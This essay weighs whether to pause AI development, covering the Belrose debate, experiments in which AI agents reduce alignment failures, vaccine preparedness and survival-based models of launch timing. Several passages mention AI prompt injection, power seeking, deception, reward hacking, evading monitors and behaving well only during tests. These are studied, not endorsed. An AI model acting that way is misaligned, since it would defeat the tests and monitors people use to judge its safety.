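Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that pausing AI early might deprive safety researchers of the systems they need to study. She led interpretability research at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, and made the argument during an online debate in September 2023.

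Belrose sees alignment as trial and error. Researchers observe how a system behaves, choose a remedy and check whether it worked. A pause would limit them to models no more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. She thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so researchers would be working on problems they had mostly solved.

She pointed to alignment research before 2020, when researchers had no system with anything like general intelligence to study. They worked mainly on theory, and she thought the results did little good and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. In her view, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) mostly assumed that programmers would write an AI's values by hand, whereas modern systems learn them from human text. She expected that during a pause progress would stall again, and plausible errors would become accepted as true because no experiment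 could refute them. Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence also assumes that safety work speeds up once the system exists.

Several people disputed her history. Daniel Filan pointed out that Bostrom's book does discuss AI that learns values. Rafael Harth argued that the failure of the older approach doesn't show that the newer one will succeed. He wrote that training a model to behave well may only make it play a nicer character, without changing the goals it would pursue in new situations.

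Others denied that researchers would run out of work. David Manheim doubted that they needed larger models. One commenter guessed that GPT-4 alone could provide enough material for hundreds of doctoral theses, or about five years of experiments. An alignment researcher said they could have done their own work in 2017, without any language model. A participant on the other side valued one year of current progress above ten years of research from before 2018. Belrose replied that she expected the research to become considerably worse, though not literally to return to pure theory.

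Perhaps the best reply was that the older research had been less useful for a different reason. Researchers didn't yet know what kind of AI they would have to align. If future systems descend from today's, much of what researchers learn now, even during a pause, should apply to them.

Later events partly support each side. Governments did not impose the pause, and developers built much more capable systems. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed a failure that nobody could have studied properly on GPT-4. But researchers have kept making useful discoveries with models far weaker than the best available.

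One compromise proposed in the debate was to set the limit higher. A commenter supposed, for illustration, that AI would become dangerous when a developer used 10³⁰ calculations to train it. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A limit of 10²³ would cause many of the problems Belrose feared, but a limit of 10²⁸ would still allow models trained with 500 times as much computing as GPT-4. The commenter admitted that nobody knew where the dangerous level was. Another pointed out that a developer could connect a hundred models, each trained with 10²⁸ calculations. The combined system would have used 10³⁰ without breaking the rule, so a limit set early can fail to prevent the risk it was written for.

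*Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, describes a related idea called the surgical pause. Developers would stop just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most advanced models to experiment on. Alexander acknowledges that people might not know when they had reached that point. They could watch for a known trigger if the risk had been identified, but with a hypothetical risk they would have to guess, and guessing too early would bring back Belrose's problem.

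Part of the discussion was about dangers that current systems can't show. One participant asked whether people were supposed to act forever on a claim that nobody could test. Another replied that people should rely on weaker evidence when collecting stronger evidence would be dangerous. A third warned that if both sides fell back on their prior beliefs, neither could persuade outsiders and the disagreement would become a conflict. This participant wanted researchers to try harder to make the claims testable before giving up.

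### An experiment on known failures

If a concrete failure is easier to fix, researchers should make quick progress once they can measure it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a relevant experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). They gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
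| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful action to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States under pressure what it internally treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the document it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
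| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic. Anthropic also employs one of the researchers and ran the fellowship that supported the work. Five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model and trained it for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent could see its own score and the other agents' scores before trying again.

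The score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.9 on a scale ending at 1 would have made 75% of the possible improvement. The agents had to improve on three to five tests at once, and the program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large. The experimenters also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents achieved 85% of the possible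 improvement, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

That comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The safer reading is that agents can search very quickly when a program can immediately check whether an idea worked.

The agents fixed known failures within days partly because people had already spent years describing them, building tests and trying remedies. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own independent-minded answers, a technique that built on research from 2023. When the experimenters removed the survey of earlier research, the improvement on sycophancy fell from 29% to 21%, although they ran this comparison only once.

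In the later version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the researchers dropped "reliably" from the title and narrowed it to failures that people already understand well. They give several reasons why the success may not extend to other failures. An unknown failure has no test, so the agents would have nothing to improve. A failure may be too slight in today's models for anyone to have built a test for it, yet become dangerous in a more capable model. Some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, so each attempt would take far longer than half an hour. Even for a known failure, agents that worked on only one test didn't find a method that succeeded on other tests.

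In another, more relevant trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This suggests that a weaker AI can help align a somewhat stronger one, though again only against failures that someone had already identified.

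*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had reported similar success in March with an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. Both experiments show that fast progress is possible when a failure is well described and tests for it exist. Neither compared progress on well-described failures with progress on vaguely described ones, so they don't directly show that a concrete description speeds up the work.

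Automated research could be misleading where there are no tests to check it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between knowingly failing to find a way to align the next AI and producing convincing research that contains a serious mistake nobody notices. In the second case, people deploy the system believing it is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect such mistakes in work that people have to judge for themselves, because human reviewers and AI agents may overlook the same errors. Most research on a hypothetical risk has to be judged this way.

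Researchers can sometimes build a measurable stand-in for a future problem. For example, people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves, and researchers can study a version of this now by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on this stand-in task. How encouraging that result is depends on how closely the task resembles the future problem, and nobody can check that yet.

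### Preparation before the threat has a name

The rapid development of vaccines against COVID-19 is the best-known evidence that people can prepare for a danger they can't yet identify.

Some of the preparation came from research unrelated to coronaviruses. Messenger RNA carries a cell's instructions for making a protein, so a vaccine made from it can cause the body to produce a harmless piece of a virus. In early experiments, the RNA itself provoked a strong immune reaction. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that changing one of the RNA's chemical building blocks largely prevented this reaction.

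Other researchers studied coronaviruses after the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003 and the discovery of MERS in 2012. They concentrated on the spike protein, which changes shape as the virus uses it to enter cells. In 2017 one group reported that two small alterations kept the MERS spike in its original shape, and that mice given the altered protein produced stronger antibodies.

Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus around 10 January 2020. By 13 January, researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the design of a vaccine that used both discoveries. The first volunteer received it 63 days later. A trial of about 30,000 people found it 94% effective against the disease, and American regulators authorised it on 18 December, a week after a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech. The mumps vaccine, previously the fastest to be developed, had taken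 about four years.

The case gives only limited support for preparing against unknown risks. Two related viruses had already killed people, so scientists knew which family to study, though not which member would come next. The RNA technique was far more general, but it has not produced a vaccine for HIV, which scientists have studied since the 1980s. Speed depended on both a general method and specific knowledge of similar viruses. Afterwards, it is also easy to pick out the preparation that helped and forget the research that came to nothing.

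### Work that can wait and work that can't

The vaccine makers succeeded partly because other scientists had completed the slow, sequential stages before the emergency. Two invented tasks show why this matters.

Suppose a danger will arrive in two years. One protective task has five steps, each of which takes a year and can't begin until the previous one ends. However many people work on it, they will have finished only two steps when the danger arrives, and the protection will be three years late. Another task, such as checking a long list of gene sequences, would take one person fifty years but can be split among many people. Twenty-five people can finish it in two years, and fifty can start a year later and still finish in time.

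For a task with both kinds of work, the shortest possible duration is:

T = S + W/n

Here S is the time in years taken by steps that must be done in sequence, W is the divisible work in person-years, and n is the number of people. Hiring reduces only W/n. The formula overstates the benefit of hiring because it leaves out the time spent training newcomers and coordinating large teams.

The five-step task is also the clearest case for a slowdown. No amount of money would let the team finish in time, but delaying the danger by three years would, provided none of the steps needs the delayed technology. For the divisible task, a government should hire people instead.

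The choice is harder when researchers can't see far enough ahead to know which threat is real. Suppose there are four equally likely threats, each requiring its own five-step task, with each step taking a year. Researchers will learn in two years which threat is real. If the danger is seven years away, they can wait for the answer and still finish in time. If it is six years away, the protection will come a year late if they wait, but a team that picks one threat today has a three in four chance of picking the wrong one.

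A foundation could solve this by starting on all four threats and abandoning three of them after two years. That would take eleven years of a team's work instead of five. But if the first two steps are the same for every threat, one team can complete them while it waits and still finish in five years. Research on messenger RNA was one such shared step.

### What people can prepare early

The most promising early work is therefore useful against several possible dangers and either takes a long time or becomes harder if delayed. Detection, tests, general-purpose defences and the ability to stop all fit this description to some degree.

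Scientists can look for viruses they don't yet know about by reading the genetic material in a city's sewage. Something similar may be possible for AI. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast the failures of each new generation of AI from what developers knew about the previous one. Developers could check its forecasts against the generations they have already built. The model would probably do best with failures that grow gradually, since a wholly new kind of failure would have few precedents.

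Researchers can't test for a specific danger until somebody can describe it, but they can build the tools for making tests beforehand. Chen and colleagues suggest software that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation that the AI would find hard to recognise as a test. They also want better methods for estimating failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. With such tools, researchers could measure a fix sooner after the first sign of a problem.

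General-purpose defences work without a precise account of the threat. Good ventilation reduces the spread of many airborne diseases. Information security, one of Karnofsky's four measures, helps prevent the theft of AI models, whatever a thief intends to do with them. Monitoring an AI's actions can catch several kinds of misbehaviour. None of these defences is complete. Ventilation won't stop a disease that spreads through water, and monitors may miss an AI that has learned what they detect.

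The ability to stop a technology is the most direct answer to Collingridge's dilemma, because it is easier to build in early than to add later. The maker of the DNA printer could design each machine to need a new permit every month, so that withholding permits would halt them all if a danger appeared. Laboratories that had kept their accounts with mail-order DNA companies could continue working while engineers fixed the fault. However, a hacker or an overcautious official could also shut down every printer. The manufacturer and its customers would need to agree beforehand on who may withhold permits and on what evidence.

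## Calculating whether the delay is worth its cost

Even if it is possible to shut down every DNA printer, doing so may not be worthwhile. Engineers could use the time to fix a fault in the screening software, but medical research would also slow down, and some people who might have lived would die. A simple calculation can show how much a delay must improve safety to outweigh the dangers of waiting.

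### A test based on the chance of survival

Suppose a technology could cause a catastrophe when it arrives but would remove most other dangers if it worked. Many people expect this of superintelligence. Let R0 be the risk of catastrophe if development proceeds now, R1 the expected risk after a delay of D years, and m the yearly background risk.

If development proceeds now, the chance of survival is 1 − R0. If people wait, they first have to get through D years of background risk, which they do with probability e^(−mD), and then through the arrival of the technology, with probability 1 − R1. Delay therefore improves the chance of survival when:

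(1 − R1) × e^(−mD) > 1 − R0

Solving for m gives the highest background risk at which the delay is still worthwhile:

m < ln[(1 − R1) / (1 − R0)] / D

Suppose a risk is 10%, and a two-year plan has a 70% chance of cutting it to 2% but otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected risk after the delay is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%, so the delay is worth its cost if m is below about 3.0% a year.

Now suppose there is no plan, only general research that reduces the risk by 5% of its value each year. Over two years, the risk falls from 10% to about 9.0%, and the limit on m is only about 0.54% a year.

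The right value of m depends on whose survival is at stake. For humanity, it is the annual chance of extinction from other causes, which is probably a fraction of a percent. For a person alive today, it is the annual chance of dying from any cause. That chance is 2.5% for someone who can expect to live another 40 years and whose risk is the same every year.

| Background risk | Yearly rate | Two-year delay with the plan | Two-year delay without it |
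|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes | About 0.16% | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| Deaths in the world today | About 0.8% | Worthwhile | Not worthwhile |
| Deaths if everyone has 40 years left on average | 2.5% | Just worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

The two death rates differ because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. The 170,000 deaths each day add up to roughly 0.8% of the world's population a year. The 2.5% figure spreads those later deaths evenly over the whole period, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

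With the plan, the delay is worthwhile on all three measures, so people who care only about those already alive can agree with people who care mainly about humanity's survival. Without the plan, the two groups disagree. Their agreement is fragile at the highest death rate. The limit would fall to 2.0% if the plan took three years instead of two, or to about 2.2% if its chance of success were 50% instead of 70%.

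All these inputs are illustrative. The test counts only survival, so it leaves out the comfort and wealth that people would miss during the delay. It assumes that the delay works everywhere, ends on time, and doesn't itself raise the background risk, for instance by provoking a war. It also assumes that a failed plan does no harm, although false confidence in the plan could make the launch more dangerous. Finally, it fixes the length of the delay beforehand, which ignores the value of anything people learn while they wait.

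The test also needs adjusting for less powerful technologies. A DNA printer wouldn't protect its owners from car accidents, so those deaths would occur with or without a delay. Therefore, m should include only the background risk that the technology would remove. That risk is small for the printer, so even a modest gain in safety could justify a short delay.

The same reasoning can set the length of a delay. Bostrom summarises Binder's 2021 paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, as finding that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. In the example without a plan, the first year of research raises the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 90.5%, a proportional improvement of about 0.56%. This exceeds the 0.16% risk of extinction from other causes, so waiting helps. It would keep helping for about 23 years, by which time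 the risk from the launch would have fallen to about 3%. If the background risk is 0.8% or 2.5%, launching immediately is best.

So a slowdown can pass the test without a written plan, but only if the research continues at that rate. If the research stalls, R1 stays equal to R0 and the delay only adds risk.

### Open Philanthropy's estimate for AI

Open Philanthropy's 2015 model, which GiveWell published, makes a similar comparison for AI. It uses a survey of people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI.

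The model spreads the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.164 points a year. It assumes that safe advanced AI would make these other risks negligible, so each year sooner that AI arrives removes that much risk.

If AI arrives sooner, there is also less time for safety research. Suppose that 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 points to 2.5. Each lost year then adds 0.125 points. This is less than the 0.164 points of other risk avoided for each year AI arrives sooner, so speeding up AI would reduce the total risk slightly.

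With a faster plan, the delay would lower total risk. A delay that removes 2.5 points of AI risk breaks even at 2.5 ÷ 0.164, or about 15 years. If a plan could halve the AI risk in five years, a five-year delay would remove 2.5 points and add only about 0.8 points of other risk.

The answer also depends on how dangerous AI is compared with all other risks. On the survey's figures, speeding up AI by a year is harmful only if it causes a relative increase of more than about 3.3% in the risk from AI. If AI were ten times as dangerous as the other risks combined, an increase of 0.12% would be enough to make speeding it up harmful. Brian Tomasik, a reader whose estimate was close to ten to one, concluded that the model still counted against speeding up AI.

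Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's estimates and described several other weaknesses. Risks from future technologies are unlikely to be the same every year. For example, if nanotechnology were due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2045 wouldn't shorten anyone's exposure to nanotechnology. The participants' 5% estimate also presumably allowed for some safety research before AI arrived. Finally, safe AI might not remove every other danger.

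McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, started from a much higher risk. He guessed that superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce this by about one percentage point. A year's delay would then be worthwhile unless it added more than about one point of other risk. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 points a year, and even Open Philanthropy's estimate of 0.164 points for all other causes is far below one point. But McAleese's one point a year is as uncertain as the 20 years in the earlier model, and each calculation depends heavily on its uncertain figure.

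### When going faster is safer

The case for speed is strongest when delay does not make the technology safer, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of a pure state risk.

Suppose a society has to spend 50 years at a level with a yearly risk of 0.2%, then another 50 at a level with a yearly risk of 0.4%, after which it is safe. Its cumulative risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which gives it a 74% chance of survival. Skipping the first level would immediately double its yearly risk, and the people alive at the time might well think they had been made less safe, but the society's chance of survival would rise to about 82%.

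Stopping for good would be worst, since the society would then face the same yearly risk forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again. After enough repetitions, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

This argument gives no reason to expect that technology ever becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore construct a second model in which technology always increases the danger unless people respond. They can respond by consuming less than technology allows, for instance by banning a risky industrial process or paying for pandemic detection. If A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people allow themselves:

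consumption = A × x

yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β, with β greater than both α and 1, and α above 0

Suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, people consume twice as much and face twice the risk. If they halve x instead, they consume as much as before and face half the original risk. A society with better technology can therefore be safer without consuming less.

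Whether a society chooses to be safer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly enough, the best policy lets the risk rise at first, then lowers it fast enough to make long-term survival possible. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner. It also makes people more careful beforehand, because they have a better future to protect.

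The result is less clear for step risks, where changing the pace alone may have no effect. With good policy, faster progress reduces these risks under more conditions, but it can still increase them.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can reverse their conclusion. Many people who want to slow AI believe that companies and governments are racing and will not take proper precautions. If they are right, a model in which policymakers respond well is only weak evidence against a slowdown. The model is still a good reason to spend some of the gains from growth on safety, whether or not anyone slows down.

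The economist Charles Jones approached the trade-off differently in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He imagined a planner deciding how long to keep using AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Bostrom reports that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that the planner would tolerate much more risk if AI lengthened people's lives, the benefit Bostrom's own paper concentrates on.

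### Launching now or never

The simplest calculation in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

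(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

The 97% figure doesn't mean that anyone should launch at a risk of 96%, because waiting might be much better than either launching immediately or never launching. When a forum reader objected to the figure, Bostrom answered that he hadn't meant to show that such a risk was acceptable. He said he had chosen 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate that life expectancy could rise even if the risk from AI were quite high.

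### Finding the best time to launch

Bostrom's next model allows for delay. Research and preparation reduce the technology's risk by a fixed percentage each year, which is the rate of safety progress. Meanwhile, 2.5% of people die each year. The table gives some of the delays that maximise life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
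| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The 31.4 years corrects a misprint in the paper, which a reader found by rebuilding the model.

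The best delay depends on how much risk waiting removes and how many people die in the meantime. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% of its value each year. Waiting one year removes about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have survived a launch, so the loss is also about two points. Because the gain and the loss are nearly equal, the best delay is only eight months.

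More precisely, the best moment comes when the remaining risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

Here m0 is the death rate before the launch (1/40), m1 is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k is the continuous rate of safety progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, k is about 0.105, and the launch should take place when the risk has fallen to about 19%.

Under the formula, the best delay is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% of its value each year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk, but the deaths during that year do as much harm as about 1.25 points of risk, so waiting does more harm than good from the start. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it drops below 1.1% within two years, and waiting longer gains little. The best delay is longest at rates in between, but for an initial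 risk of 50%, no constant rate of progress would justify waiting more than about ten years.

The length of the delay depends heavily on the death rate. With a rate of 0.8% a year instead of 2.5%, the same formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months. Eleven years is probably somewhat too long, since the death rate of the people alive today will rise as they age. But the result suggests that many of Bostrom's shorter delays are short partly because people die too soon in his model.

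He also tested other assumptions, adding them one at a time:

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | Launch now |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after a successful launch is also twice as good | Launch now | Launch now |
| Extra years are also worth less the more a person already has | 1.1 years | 4.4 years |

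Discounting lengthens the delay because it gives less weight to centuries of extra life in the distant future. The prospect of a better life after the launch shortens it because people want that life to begin soon. The last assumption makes people more cautious. Few would accept a coin toss that might double their remaining years or kill them immediately.

Even with that caution, the best launch date in the model can carry a very high risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the chance of killing everyone is still 20.6%. A regulator who set a fixed ceiling of, say, 1% would wait much longer.

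### Pausing once the system exists

Safety progress is unlikely to be constant. Like Belrose, Bostrom thinks researchers learn more from an advanced system than from its weaker predecessors, because they can test the real system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He therefore expects a burst of progress once the system exists, followed by a slowdown as researchers solve the easier problems.

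One of his scenarios uses these rates:

| Period after the system exists | Length | Yearly fall in the risk | Share of the initial risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 70% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| Very slow progress | No end | 2% | Continues to fall |

The best length for a pause depends on the system's initial risk. It is 3.6 months for a risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each pause ends exactly when progress slows, because another year of research is then no longer worth the wait.

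Bostrom also considers someone who could control the whole schedule. Suppose superintelligence is normally five years away, and research reduces the risk by only 5% a year until then. If the initial risk is 20%, the best course is to build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. If the initial risk is 80%, it is better to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years. He summarises the general approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning quick development followed by a pause before launch.

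Plan A also lets AI advance before the main stop, but it depends less on the exact timing of a burst. Bostrom's rates are assumptions. If the burst never came, hurrying would be a mistake. In the example with an initial risk of 20%, the developers would have given up five years of research that could have removed about 23% of the risk. They might also find that they couldn't study the system safely, or that competitors wouldn't let them pause once it existed.

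Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. If people's death rate fell to that of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as the system existed, the best pause for an initial risk of 50% would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people also discounted the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, the best pause would be 14.9 years. But if the world became more dangerous and the death rate doubled, the best pause for an initial risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to about 6.6 months.

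One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence, even though it would change his results considerably. Bostrom replied that progress against ageing has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. His reply is sensible, but he still doesn't estimate the probability.

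### Launching when the tests look good

In the models so far, people know how dangerous the system is. In a further model, Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers run a new test each time their work reduces the risk by another 20% of its value. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times out of five.

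Before any test, the average risk is 50%. If researchers tested the system immediately, a pass would lower that estimate to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%.

The best policy is then to launch after enough good results and to keep working after bad ones. Unlike a fixed launch date, this policy makes the wait longer when the risk is higher. With the rates of progress in the table above, the average wait is 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1%, 4.9 years if it was 50%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

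Testing doesn't always make the launch later or safer. In this scenario it delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5.1 and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where the five years of slower progress reduce the risk by 10% a year instead of 5%, testing brings the launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People still gain on average, because they wait less time for systems that seem fairly safe.

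This model supports making a test result the condition for ending a pause. But it assumes that more dangerous systems fail tests more often. If a dangerous system could recognise the tests and behave well during them, as Kokotajlo fears, each pass would bring its launch closer. Bostrom notes that the people in charge must also be willing to act on bad results.

He doesn't propose any of these models as policy. A real pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. It could also push research into military programmes or become permanent. The survival test leaves out these possibilities, any of which could outweigh a small calculated benefit.

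### Whose interests count

Bostrom's 2026 models consider only people who are already alive, and the best launch date differs even among them. Someone old or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. People whose lives are hard also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, so giving extra weight to the worst off tends to favour an earlier launch.

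If a person needs only about 70 years for a full life, the young have much more to lose than the old, and the best time to launch superintelligence would be significantly later. Bostrom rejects this view. He argues that people may value extra years less in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

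Counting future generations changes the answer much more. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom showed that very long delays in technological development could in theory be best if they made an existential catastrophe less likely. Suppose humanity could last for a billion years. Raising its chance of doing so by one percentage point would add ten million years on average, far more than a delay of a few decades would take away. The main drawback of waiting is then the risk that something else destroys humanity first. This is why a wait of about 23 years was justified in the example without a plan when only extinction counted, but no wait was justified when ordinary deaths also counted.

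Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's decision to study existing people first and leave future generations for later work. He considers this irresponsible because superintelligence might arrive before the later work does. He also complains that policymakers may take Bostrom's conclusions literally, while Bostrom can always say that they follow from the assumptions and aren't his own recommendations.

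Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom mostly considers how long and how well people live, and neglects what they want. Häggström is alive now and cares about future generations, but the model doesn't count that preference. He suspects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of universal death in return for living to 1,000. Overruling them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism. He also notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

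Readers made similar criticisms on the forum where Bostrom posted the paper. Jan Kulveit argued that the models ignore things people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end and a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He said the wish for humanity to survive would need a separate analysis. He didn't consider the interests of existing people the only correct standard, but thought they could form part of a more complete view, so it was worth working out what they implied.

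Kulveit also thought the comparison with surgery left out the patient's right to decide. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the options. That is true, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point about consent. A heart patient risks only their own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including those of people who would have refused.

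Another critic said that no government is indifferent to human extinction, and cited climate change and nuclear waste policies designed for many decades ahead. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens and often leave debts to future ones. He thought their behaviour was closer to his 2026 assumptions than to counting all possible future people equally. Both may be right, because a government can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. Most of the disagreement is over positions between caring less and not caring at all.

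A further objection concerned fairness. If 97% of people were certain to die and the rest gained 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gains 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the first option horrifying, and the second seems even worse to anyone who wants humanity to continue. Bostrom answered that the simple model ignores inequality and the declining value of extra years. He also saw a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing technology to progress. His later models account for the declining value of extra years, but they still count the end of humanity as no worse than the deaths of the people in it.

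One reader calculated how much a small concern for future generations would change the results. Suppose people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. They could expect to live another 1,008 years, compared with 1,120 under the purely selfish choice.

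## Whether to slow when the risk is unclear or no plan exists

Bostrom's models, like the simpler survival test, start with estimates of the risk and of how fast research reduces it. For many technologies, nobody can estimate either. Some people think this makes the four conditions too strict. They argue that waiting has value because people learn while they wait, or that a large danger with no plan to avert it is the strongest reason to stop.

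### The value of keeping a choice open

The argument from learning comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions to develop natural areas. If a government leaves a forest standing this year, it can still turn the land into farms next year, but if it clears the forest, it can't get the old one back. Leaving the forest alone therefore has extra value if people may soon learn how much the forest is worth. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value."

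The same reasoning applies to the DNA printer. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow sales, and can't reverse the decision because people will copy the design. It considers two periods and measures everything in the same invented units:

- Sales in the first period bring a benefit of 10, before anyone has misused a printer.
- There is an 80% chance that the printer is harmless, in which case the second period brings a benefit of 50.
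- There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case the second period brings a loss of 100.

Selling now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 30. This is more than zero, so a government that considers only selling now or never selling will allow sales.

But suppose a study will show by the second period whether the printer is dangerous. A government that waits gives up the first benefit of 10 and then allows sales only if the printer is harmless. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 50 = 40, so it is the better choice even though the printer is probably harmless.

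Without the study, waiting would be worth only 20, since the government would allow sales later knowing no more than it does now. The study adds another 20, which economists call the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes this from the value of simply being able to act later, which here is also 20. His rule is to go ahead immediately only if the net value of doing so exceeds the sum of these two values. The net value of going ahead now is 30 and the sum is 40, so the government should wait.

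The result depends on these assumptions. The government should allow sales now if the chance of danger were below 10%, because the benefit of early sales would then outweigh the expected loss, or if it could recall every printer before anyone misused one. If the study would detect only half of all dangerous designs, waiting would be worth 30, the same as selling now.

Delay can have option value even without an identified risk, but only if there is a source of new information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that delay gains nothing if people can't learn more in the meantime.

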